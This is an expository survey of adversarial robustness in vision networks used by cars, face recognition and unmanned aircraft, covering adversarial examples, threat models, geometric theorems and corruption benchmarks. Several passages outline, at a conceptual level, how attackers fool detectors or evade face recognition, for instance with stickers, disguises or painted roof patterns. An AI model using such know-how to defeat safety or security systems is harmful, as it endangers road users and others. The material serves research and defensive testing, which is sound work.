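# Why the weaknesses of neural networks must be studied in safety-critical vision systems

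## The case for looking for failures

A vision network is a neural network that takes an image and returns labels, object positions, distances or an identity. Automated cars use vision networks to find lanes, road signs and pedestrians. Face recognition systems use them to link a photograph to a person, and unmanned aircraft use them to pick out objects on the ground. Many of these networks score highly in standard tests but fail in bad weather, when the scene differs from the training images, or when someone tries to deceive them. For more than a decade, researchers have argued that developers and regulators should look for these failures deliberately before the network is deployed in a car or a police department, so that people know what performance to expect and can build defences where they need them. This advice depends on several factual claims, any of which could be false.

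### How developers train and test a vision network

The network receives an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. The final layer produces a score for every possible answer. Training adjusts the weights to give the right answer the highest score.

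In *Requirements for Developing Robust Neural Networks*, Hyatt and Lee (2019) describe the usual procedure for developing a classifier, a network that assigns each image to one of a fixed number of classes. Developers collect many labelled examples of each class and split them into a training set, a validation set and a test set. They feed the training images to the network and adjust its weights to increase the share it classifies correctly. After each round they check its accuracy on the validation images, and they stop when that accuracy levels off. If the accuracy is too low, they change the network's design and start again. Finally, they run the best network on the test set and report its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly.

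Training of this kind works on an average. In the notation of Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

where N is the number of training images, x is an image, y is its correct label and L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. A rare kind of image has little influence on this sum. If one picture in 100,000 shows a stop sign half buried in snow, the network can get it wrong at almost no cost to the average.

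The test set does not fix this, because it usually comes from the same random split as the training set. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) states the underlying assumption that all training and test images are drawn independently from one probability distribution. While that holds, clean accuracy is a fair estimate of how the network will perform on more images from the same source, but it does not guarantee similar accuracy on images from elsewhere. A distribution shift is a difference between the images a network was trained on and those it receives in use, and it can be as simple as a change in brightness.

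*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In every training picture, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved, because it had learned to use position instead of shape. A rule that counted white pixels would also have passed the original test, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more pictures from the same source could not have shown whether the network used shape, position or pixel count.

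The convolutional networks commonly used on photographs could not take that shortcut, but they take others. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach. They also describe a pneumonia classifier that did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. Hyatt and Lee see a similar mechanism in face recognition. If the training set contains few dark-skinned women, so does the validation set, and the problem doesn't show in the accuracy figure.

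### The discovery of adversarial examples

People were fooling learned classifiers before anyone worried about cameras. Serban and colleagues date the first publication to 2004, when researchers got spam past simple filters by altering the text of the emails. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) described a more general method in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper that went online later. They calculated which small change to an input would lower a classifier's malicious score fastest, made it and repeated the step. Their main target was software that detects malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Keywords are easy to add to a PDF but hard to remove, so the researchers allowed only additions. Five to ten additions got nearly every malicious file past a linear classifier.

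The neural networks in that study looked much harder to fool at first. Their output hardly changed around most malicious files, so the search had no direction to follow and stalled. It succeeded far more often once the researchers added a term that pulled it towards typical harmless files. The early failures were therefore due to the weakness of the search rather than the strength of the classifier. The study did not cover deep vision networks, though. Its only images were handwritten digits, which it classified with a linear model.

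Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, extended the search for failures to deep networks and photographs. They looked for the smallest change that would make a network give a correctly classified image a wrong label of their choice. For every network and every sample they studied, they found a change that a person could hardly see. In one set of published examples, a leading network of the time labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. They called such images "adversarial examples". The altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data. Across six digit classifiers, error rates on images designed to fool another classifier ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair.

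The following year, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) presented a quick way to make them. A single calculation shows which way to shift every pixel to make an error more likely. One network misclassified 89.4% of test images of handwritten digits after a shift that left the digits readable. Goodfellow and his colleagues compared good test results to a Potemkin village, a convincing front with little behind it. They also described finding the flaw as an opportunity to fix it, and tried adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked images so that it learns to resist them. Researchers are still studying the cause of the errors, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

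Much of the early literature reserved the term "adversarial example" for inputs with changes too small to notice. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) prefer to include any input that someone has designed to make a model err. This broader definition is more useful for cars and cameras because an attacker often has no reason to be subtle.

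### Average and worst-case performance

Robustness is how well a network keeps its performance when its input changes in a stated way. It depends heavily on who or what chooses the change. Szegedy and colleagues tested one small digit-recognition network with random noise and with changes designed to cause errors. The designed changes, averaging 0.058 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, made it misclassify every training image. Larger random noise, of 0.1, caused no errors. A tester who had tried only noise would have called the network robust, which was true on average but not for the designed changes.

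Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, put the gap in numbers. Suppose that a system fails once in a billion random situations. A tester who tries a million of them sees at least one failure with probability

$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^{6}}$$

which is just under 0.1%. The test can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. Yet a camera that takes 30 images a second gets through a billion in a little over a year of continuous running, and a fleet of 1,000 cars does so in about nine hours. If a capable adversary who is trying to cause a failure cannot do so, Carlini and colleagues argue, chance is unlikely to do it either.

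That inference depends on the strength of the attack. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) argues that a score against a fixed attack matters only to the extent that the attack would find errors where they exist. Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated limit. The limit is the largest change an attacker may make to an image, measured by a chosen mathematical distance. For example, no pixel may change by more than a certain amount. A better attack can lower the measured accuracy but never raise it, so the published number is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A certified defence avoids this problem because it comes with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the answer.

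Even robust accuracy is partly an average. As Gilmer and colleagues point out, it uses the worst change the attack can find for each test image but then averages over the images, so it gives no guarantee for the worst image. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the robustness literature, lists eight assumptions that the field relies on but has never explicitly validated. One is that average robustness approximates worst-case safety.

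A wrong answer on one image does not necessarily cause a crash, because a car combines many images, often with data from other sensors, before it brakes. One network's errors can fade or grow before they reach the system level, meaning the behaviour of the whole vehicle or product. For this reason, *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for controllers that predict the effects of their own actions, recommends evaluating robustness across the whole pipeline.

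### Accidents, attacks and threat models

Vision systems can fail even when nobody is attacking them. Gilmer and colleagues mention stop signs that blow over in the wind and pedestrians whose shirts have road signs printed on them. An attacker might instead put stickers on the stop sign. A face recognition system can produce a false match, linking an image to the wrong person, because its training set held few similar faces. A banned visitor might also evade the system by choosing a disguise that fools the cameras without making the guards suspicious.

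An unmanned aircraft might carry a detector trained only on photographs taken in clear weather. Haze might make it miss a vehicle. An opponent could also make it miss the vehicle by painting a pattern on the roof. This would be a hiding attack, which makes a real object go undetected. Painting a picture of a vehicle on bare ground would be an appearing attack, which makes a system detect an object that is not there.

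A safety engineer can in principle estimate the rate of accidental failures from miles driven or faces scanned. But an attacker chooses the moment and the input, so a low failure rate in ordinary use doesn't show that a system is safe from attack. To assess that risk, the engineer needs a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. An attacker may want any error or a particular one, such as a match to a named employee.

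The attacker's knowledge of the network matters most when comparing experiments. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the network, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the network's internals but may be able to submit images and see the answers. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) adds a grey-box level, at which the attacker shares some component with the target, such as a publicly available part of the network.

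An attacker without access to a network can still build a substitute and design an attack on it that may also work against the original, which is called transfer. Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes on only 100 files and evaded the real PDF detectors almost as often as with full knowledge. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume a white-box attacker, following the old security principle that designs do not stay secret. A defence that withstands such an attacker also withstands less informed ones, but the reverse does not hold.

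### Four premises

With these distinctions in place, the argument for deliberate study comes down to four premises:

1. Standard accuracy hides failures that matter.
2. Cars, face recognition systems and unmanned aircraft meet the conditions, or the opponents, that trigger those failures.
3. Deliberate search finds failures that ordinary testing misses.
4. What the search finds changes people's expectations and leads to defences that work.

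Hyatt and Lee, both at the US Army Research Laboratory, wrote for non-technical policymakers and others who buy, use and regulate neural networks. They call validation accuracy necessary but not sufficient. They want developers also to measure how well a network resists attack, whether a person can understand its decisions and whether it is overconfident on images unlike its training data. Their most practical proposal is to set a robustness standard in advance and redesign any network that misses it. They also suggest extending the software that designs networks automatically so that it optimises for more than accuracy, and in the long run they want a better theory of machine learning. They do not accept human supervision as a substitute, because even experts tend to trust output that looks authoritative. Their position paper draws on experiments published elsewhere and does not itself test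 whether the proposals work.

Security researchers begin by considering what an attacker might do. Biggio and colleagues want designers to find weaknesses before an attacker does, measure the damage attacks could do and prepare countermeasures. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a ten-year history of the field, repeats the advice to simulate attacks in advance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers voluntary guidance on such attacks and warns that their consequences are greater in high-stakes uses. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) applies the argument to cars and lists the tasks at risk, including sign recognition, vehicle detection and lane finding.

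The argument for looking for failures does not depend on there being an attacker. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) notes that one may want to know how a self-driving car copes with the worst case even if nobody expects an attempt to crash it. *Testing the blind spots in artificial intelligence*, from the Saudi university KAUST, makes a similar point about rare "edge" cases.

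Each premise calls for a different kind of evidence. Mathematics and benchmarks can help show whether standard accuracy hides failures. A proof can show that errors lie close to correctly classified images, but not that anyone will ever encounter them. A benchmark can compare the same networks' scores on ordinary and changed images. If high scores on ordinary images reliably meant high scores on changed ones, standard accuracy would be a good enough guide and the premise would fail.

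Finding out whether real conditions and real opponents trigger the failures requires crash investigations, fleet statistics, police records and case reports. Gilmer and colleagues raise the most serious objection, which is that attackers often have more practical options. Someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag on it without knowing any machine learning. At a guarded checkpoint, an impostor would prefer a good mask that deceives both guard and camera to patterned glasses that deceive only the camera. Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. If field records showed that opponents always chose simpler methods, much of the attack research would have little practical use. The objection doesn't apply to accidents, however, and a lack of recorded failures may mean only that nobody noticed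 or reported them.

Attack experiments and product tests both provide evidence about whether it is useful to search deliberately for failures. The best evidence would come from putting the same product through ordinary testing and a directed search, then comparing the failures each found. A successful laboratory attack on a single network is weaker evidence, since the rest of the vehicle may catch the error. The case for deliberate search would be much weaker if ordinary testing found the same failures, or if the rest of the vehicle caught the extra ones.

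Surveys can show whether engineers and drivers change their expectations when they learn of such failures. Defences need a harsher test, with attacks by people who know exactly how they work. A defence that survives for years under a realistic threat model would support the last premise, while a series of defences each broken by the next attack would count against it. Price also matters, since Hyatt and Lee expect robust networks to be larger and to cost much more to develop than the industry standard of the time, and they predict "sticker shock" among buyers.

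## What mathematics says about errors close to correct images

A network can classify an image correctly and misclassify an almost identical copy. Researchers have proposed several mathematical explanations, and which one is correct affects the first premise, that standard accuracy hides failures that matter. If imperfect training causes these errors, they might disappear as standard accuracy improves, but higher accuracy will not remove them if they follow from the geometry of images or from the way training rewards accuracy.

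### Many small changes add up

The simplest explanation needs only multiplication. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the products to get a score. Goodfellow and colleagues considered an attacker who may change every value by at most ε. The attacker raises the values that have positive weights and lowers those that have negative ones, so that every change pushes the score in the same direction. With n input values and an average weight size of m, the score moves by

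$$\epsilon\, m\, n$$

A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values. If the average weight size is 0.01 and the attacker changes each value by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record, the score shifts by about 5.9. In a standard two-class classifier, that can turn 95% confidence in the right class into 95% confidence in the wrong one. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and if all the weights have size 0.01, they typically shift the score by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less.

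Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave almost linearly because designers choose components that are easy to train and close to linear. Their main evidence was the success of the single-step attack, which treats the network as linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption directly. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the linear explanation were strictly true, an image and its adversarial copy should lie in the same region. They did not, and the network behaved less linearly along the path between them than along a path in a random direction.

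That result refutes the strict version, but a function made of many flat pieces can still be nearly straight overall, so the sum above may be a fair approximation over short distances. The sum describes only a tendency, because a deep network with enough units can represent a function that resists small changes, as Goodfellow and colleagues themselves pointed out. Ordinary training doesn't require the network to learn such a function.

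### What errors in noise reveal

Szegedy and colleagues found that small designed changes fooled a digit classifier far more reliably than larger random noise did. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2015) proves that such a gap exists for linear and quadratic classifiers. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula relating errors from designed changes to errors from random noise and tests it on deep networks.

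Their argument begins with a correctly classified image and a flat boundary at distance d, beyond which every answer is wrong. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. Now add random noise with standard deviation σ to every value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has, and the network errs when it exceeds d. If this happens in a share μ of cases, then

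$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

If noise with σ = 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, causes errors 1% of the time, the inverse normal function gives about −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. The typical length of the noise is σ√n, or 38.8 for an image with 150,528 values. A network can therefore withstand 99% of random changes of length 38.8 and still fail on a well-chosen change almost 170 times shorter. This gap comes from the number of pixels, since with only three input values the typical noise would be shorter than the distance to the error.

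Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues measured both quantities on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, a large set of photographs. For most test images, the nearest error they could find was about as far away as the formula predicts, but individual images can differ a lot. For one picture of a panda, the rate at which noise changed the network's label to "miniature poodle" implied that the nearest error with that label was at distance 0.246. Using an attack, they found one at 0.189, and when they allowed any wrong label, they found an error at 0.024.

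A related theorem holds for a boundary of any shape. If a classifier misclassifies a share μ of noisy copies of an image, and μ is below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Any other shape brings the errors closer than a flat boundary would. The five networks that Ford and colleagues compared with this limit were already close to it, so the only way to push errors much further from noisy images was to make fewer errors in noise. The theorem covers only images that already contain noise. For clean images there is only the measured pattern, which has exceptions. Adversarial training made one digit classifier more resistant to small changes but no better in noise.

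### When nearby errors are unavoidable

Other theorems concern whether any classifier could avoid adversarial examples. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) treat an image as a point in a cube that has one dimension for each pixel value. When a cube has many dimensions, almost every point lies a short distance from any region that fills half of it. A classifier divides the whole cube among its classes. If a class fills no more than half, most points of the cube lie a short distance from a point that the classifier labels differently.

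For real classes, the result depends on how tightly their images cluster. Let U be the density of the class at its most crowded point, relative to an even spread over the whole cube. A random image of the class is then either misclassified already or within distance ε of a wrong answer, with probability at least

$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^{2}}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

If U is 1, this probability is 99.97% at a distance of 1. That is a tiny change, since an all-black and an all-white image with 150,528 values are 388 apart. But U = 1 would mean that a picture of a cat was equally likely to be any pattern of pixels. If the class instead spread evenly over half the range of each value, which is still less concentrated than real photographs of cats, U would be 2 to the power 150,528. The theorem would then guarantee nothing until the distance reached about 129, a third of the way from black to white.

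Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this escape and mention others. For example, a classifier could be allowed to answer "don't know", although an attacker could then push good images into that category. It also matters how changes are measured. Many experiments limit how much each pixel value can change, and under that limit the theorem for the cube guarantees very little.

Shafahi and colleagues also tested the popular idea that images are easier to attack simply because they have many pixels. They enlarged pictures of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones, and networks with ordinary training became much easier to fool. But they proved that enlargement does not make the best possible classifier more vulnerable if the limit on the attacker's changes grows in step with the image, so the extra weakness came from training. Digits enlarged to 3,136 values were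 also much harder to attack than CIFAR-10 pictures with 3,072, so the complexity of the images seems to matter more than their size. They conclude that the question in their title is ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replace the cube with a more realistic assumption. They suppose that a smooth function generates every image from a list of k random numbers, as some image-generating networks do. Smooth means that changing the list by a given distance changes the image by at most L times as much. If no class holds more than half of the images, then for any classifier the share of images within distance η of a different answer is at least

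$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\eta^{2}/2L^{2}}$$

At η = 2L this is 83%. If L is 1 and images are on average as long as the lists that generate them, a change of 2 is about 20% of an image's length when k is 100, but only 2% when k is 10,000. The result holds for every classifier, including the human eye, so either small changes can fool people too, or natural photographs do not come from a smooth function of very many random numbers.

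Fawzi and colleagues compared this limit with actual networks. For CIFAR-10, they calculated that a change of 10% of the image's length must be enough to alter the answer for a quarter of the images. The two networks with ordinary training needed a change of only about 0.02%, and one with adversarial training needed 0.2%. The researchers acknowledge that the limit may be loose. Even so, the theorem accounts for only a small part of the weakness they measured, and most of that weakness could in principle be removed.

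More recent theory has mostly refined these results. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that various convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples. Flawed training data therefore cannot be the only cause, although training moves the weights far from their random values. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports experiments in which adversarial examples became easier to construct as the number of input values grew. It leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. The experiment with enlarged digits suggests that, for simple images at least, the network and its training cause much of the problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general theory of deep learning, treats the geometric theorems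 as a warning but questions whether they alone explain adversarial examples in practice. It adds that even if a robust classifier exists, efficient algorithms may not be able to find it.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation of these errors. They adjusted many samples of random noise until a network was at least 90% confident that each showed, say, a cat, then measured in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while real images of a class varied in only 10 to 20. If the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction of image space, every picture of a dog must be close to it. Across 18 networks, those whose regions extended in fewer directions tended to be more robust.

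That correlation is the best evidence for their account, but it doesn't show which causes which. Their simplified model, which treats each region as an ellipsoid, also puts a random image about 7 units from a full-dimensional region, much farther than the maximum change of about 1.7 units that the usual attack limit on CIFAR-10 allows.

### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

Networks with adversarial training usually score lower on unaltered images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, devised a model in which no classifier can avoid this cost. Each example has a label, +1 or −1, and two kinds of evidence about it:

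- One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise.
- A large number D of weak features each follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on η times the label, where η is tiny.

A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but a classifier that averages 10,000 of them, with η = 0.03, is right more than 99% of the time. By shifting every feature by 2η, here 0.06, an attacker can make all the weak features point to the opposite label. The same shift hardly affects the strong feature.

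Any classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy. The strong feature is misleading in 5% of examples. To make only 1% errors overall, the classifier must get at least four in five of those examples right, which means following the weak features over the strong one. The attacker takes an ordinary example, in which the strong feature is correct, and reverses the weak ones. The classifier cannot distinguish the result from an example with a misleading strong feature, so it follows the weak features at least four times in five and is wrong. At best it is right on a fifth of the ordinary examples, which make up 95% of the total, and this gives 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack. More training data would not help, because the conflict is built into the examples.

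Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that photographs do not resemble this model, because its classes overlap while those in real image collections are well apart. They measured the smallest distance between any two training images of different classes in four collections, defining distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value. It was 0.212 for CIFAR-10 and 0.094 for photographs of house numbers, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images from the latter. The usual attack limit for both is 0.031.

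If images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than r. It only has to assign each image to the nearest class, because a changed image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other.

The proof is sound, but its classifier requires the distance to every possible image of each class, including images nobody has photographed, and a developer has only a sample. Yang and colleagues found that networks trained for robustness did much better on their training images than on new ones, and they blame current training methods for the loss of accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also finds that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that work on new images, and stresses the amount of training data. Tsipras and colleagues had already noted that even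 where a classifier can be both accurate and robust, standard training may produce one that relies on fragile evidence. The conflict between accuracy and robustness has therefore been proved only for their model, not for photographs. Either way, a carmaker choosing among today's networks has to give up some accuracy to gain robustness.

### Real but fragile patterns

The weak features in that model are genuine evidence, and several of the same researchers later looked for equivalent features in photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image. Ordinary training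 does not distinguish between the two, so a model will use a faint texture as readily as ears or a tail, even though no person notices the texture.

In their main experiment, they take a picture of a dog and choose another class at random, perhaps "cat". They alter the picture slightly so that an ordinary network classifies it as a cat, and change its label to "cat". They do this for the whole training set. To a person, the result would look like thousands of normal pictures with the wrong labels. They then train a new network on these pictures and test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

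The new network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10% and ordinary training gives 95.3%. It should have learned nothing useful if adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of the first network. In a harder version, Ilyas and colleagues chose the new label by a fixed rule, so that all dogs might be labelled as cats. The features a person can see were then consistently paired with the wrong class, but the network still scored 43.7%. The changes must have contained patterns that help to identify cats.

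Ilyas and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, rebuilding the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a substantially robust network. Fragile patterns may also explain why attacks made for one network can fool another, since networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn the same patterns. When the team trained five network designs on the relabelled images, the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

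Ilyas and colleagues report two qualifications. Gabriel Goh found that a little of the visible evidence leaks into the version with random labels and accounts for a small part of its score. This objection does not apply to the version with the fixed rule, because the visible evidence there counts against the right answer. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not rely on useful patterns, and networks trained on them learned nothing of value, so some adversarial examples are mere quirks. The experiments establish that fragile patterns exist and that networks use them, so these patterns are a cause of adversarial examples, though not the only one.

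This supports the first premise more directly than the geometric theorems do. Relying on fragile patterns raises a network's test score, just as recognising cows by the grass does, because both work on the test images.

### How large a smooth network must be

A robust network needs to be smooth, meaning that its output changes little when its input does. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that smoothness requires size. They measure it with the Lipschitz constant, the greatest change in output per unit change in input anywhere. For a network with p adjustable weights that fits n training examples of dimension d more closely than the noise in their labels should allow, the constant is at least of the order of

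$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

About n weights can be enough to fit n examples. To fit them smoothly takes about n times d.

The proof uses the fact that a smooth function of many variables stays close to its average almost everywhere. A function with Lipschitz constant C therefore has a chance of at most about exp(−nd/C²) of matching n noisy labels. A larger network can represent more functions, but their number grows only exponentially with p, so it is very unlikely that any of them fits unless p is at least about nd/C².

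The theorem assumes that the labels contain some randomness, that the weights are not extremely large and that the distribution of images has the "close to average" property, called isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) derives a version without the isoperimetry assumption. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers networks with several outputs and data in which each example depends on the one before. Both cases are closer to that of a camera on a moving car, which produces a stream of similar frames.

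In a passage they call highly speculative, Bubeck and Sellke also estimated how many weights a robust network for ImageNet would need. From the dataset's roughly 14 million images and a guess at the effective dimension of photographs, they arrived at 10 to 100 billion. Robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. The estimate fits Hyatt and Lee's expectation that robust networks will be larger and more expensive. Large size is necessary for robustness but does not guarantee it. The Lipschitz constant also measures how steep the network is at its steepest point, which may be far from any real photograph.

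### Why a distance is not a failure rate

These results establish one part of the first premise, that high clean accuracy does not imply robustness. Choosing by clean accuracy can even favour the less robust network. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, a buyer who preferred 99% clean accuracy to 95% would get the classifier that collapses under attack. The experiment with relabelled images gives good reason to expect similar mistakes with photographs. The proofs contain almost no information about whether the hidden failures matter in use, which is an empirical question.

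Most of these results concern the distance from an image to the nearest error, whereas a failure rate depends on how often the camera receives an image on the wrong side of the boundary. In the earlier example, with a flat boundary 0.23 away, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 causes errors in 1% of images. With the same network and distance, the rate falls to fewer than two in a million if the standard deviation is 0.05 and rises to about 12% if it is 0.2. To predict the rate for a car, an engineer would need to know the noise in its camera and how often the car meets glare, snow or a bent sign, none of which resembles independent noise on each pixel.

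The number of failures caused by attacks can't be calculated from the mathematics alone, because it depends on how many people try and what access they have. Someone who knows the network and can edit the pixels can use the error at 0.23 every time. Most people who want to deceive a car cannot edit its pixels, so they have to change something on the road, and the change must still work at different distances, from different angles and in different lighting. Yang and colleagues warn that small pixel changes cover only a small portion of possible attacks, and that driving calls for a much broader notion of robustness than researchers had studied.

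## How accuracy falls on ordinary changed images

Researchers use benchmarks to estimate how often a network will fail on pictures that nobody designed to fool it, a rate that theorems about nearby errors don't predict. A benchmark is a fixed collection of images on which anyone can test a network. Some benchmarks consist of new photographs, and others of old photographs with simulated fog, blur or damage.

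### New photographs from the same source

The mildest change is to use new photographs of the same kinds of object. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. For ImageNet, they searched Flickr for pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. They then tested networks from about a decade of research on the old and new sets.

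Every network was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Chance in the choice of images could account for only about one point. The newest networks tended to lose the least, and the ranking hardly changed. If the drop had come from developers tuning their networks to the old test images over the years, the newest networks should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded instead that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracy on ImageNet returned almost exactly to its original level. A buyer who relied on the old test would therefore have chosen nearly the best network but overestimated its accuracy on new images.

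Part of the fall came from how the two sets were matched. Pictures were matched by the share of workers who agreed that each one showed the stated object, and because few workers judged each picture, some poor ones were accepted by chance. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured these shares again and corrected for the bias. After the correction, only about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point fall on ImageNet remained unexplained.

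Newer networks still score lower on the rebuilt set than on the original. *DINOv3* (2025) presents Meta's network of the same name, which has 7 billion weights and learned from unlabeled images. The paper also reports scores for competitors such as PEcore, which learned from captioned images. The table compares both with three networks that Recht and colleagues tested, and its last column shows how much the share of wrong answers grew.

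| Network | Original ImageNet test | Rebuilt test | Fall in points | Growth in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 29% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 52% |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 63% |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 7.0 | 60% |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 81.6% | 7.7 | 72% |

The drop in accuracy, measured in percentage points, has shrunk by about a third since PNASNet, the best ImageNet network in the 2019 study. But the drop has hardly changed relative to the error rate on the original test.

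### Noise, blur and weather

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, altered ImageNet pictures by computer in 15 ways. These include camera noise, blur from movement or poor focus, snow, frost, fog and heavy JPEG compression. Each comes in five strengths, and the resulting benchmark is called ImageNet-C. For each corruption c, they add up a network's error rates E over the five strengths s and divide by the total for AlexNet, an early deep network:

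$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The average over all 15 corruptions, as a percentage, is the network's corruption score. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored 76.7. It did worst on blur like that of frosted glass (89) and best on changes in brightness (57). Most of its advantage over AlexNet came from its higher accuracy on clean pictures. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's errors on clean pictures, they found that the corruptions reduced the accuracy of ResNets about as much as that of AlexNet.

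DINOv3 has a corruption score of 19.6, roughly a quarter of ResNet-50's, so this loss has shrunk a great deal. But clean accuracy is a poor guide to which current network will handle corrupted images best. SigLIP 2 beats DINOv3 on clean ImageNet pictures, 89.1% to 88.4%, yet its corruption score is 30.0, which means about 50% more errors. A buyer who chose between them by clean accuracy would get the network that does worse in noise, blur and simulated weather. This is direct evidence for the first premise, that standard accuracy hides failures that matter, at least if the buyer's cameras face such conditions.

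*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines how altering an image affects the embeddings produced by OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINOv2. An embedding is a list of numbers representing an image, which other software uses to classify the image or estimate distances. Simulated frosted glass lowered the accuracy of one ImageNet classifier by 9.4%. Average accuracy fell roughly in line with how much the embedding changed, so a developer can estimate the loss in accuracy without labelling new images. Extra training made the embeddings change less without making them less useful.

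### Familiar objects at odd angles

An object's orientation can also make it hard to recognise. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn and colleagues rotated three-dimensional computer models of familiar objects until networks misclassified them. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) places this work on the boundary between attacks and ordinary shifts. The search uses the network's weights, as a white-box attack does, but it does not limit how far the object can turn. Unusual poses can also occur without an attacker, as when a lorry lies on its side after a crash.

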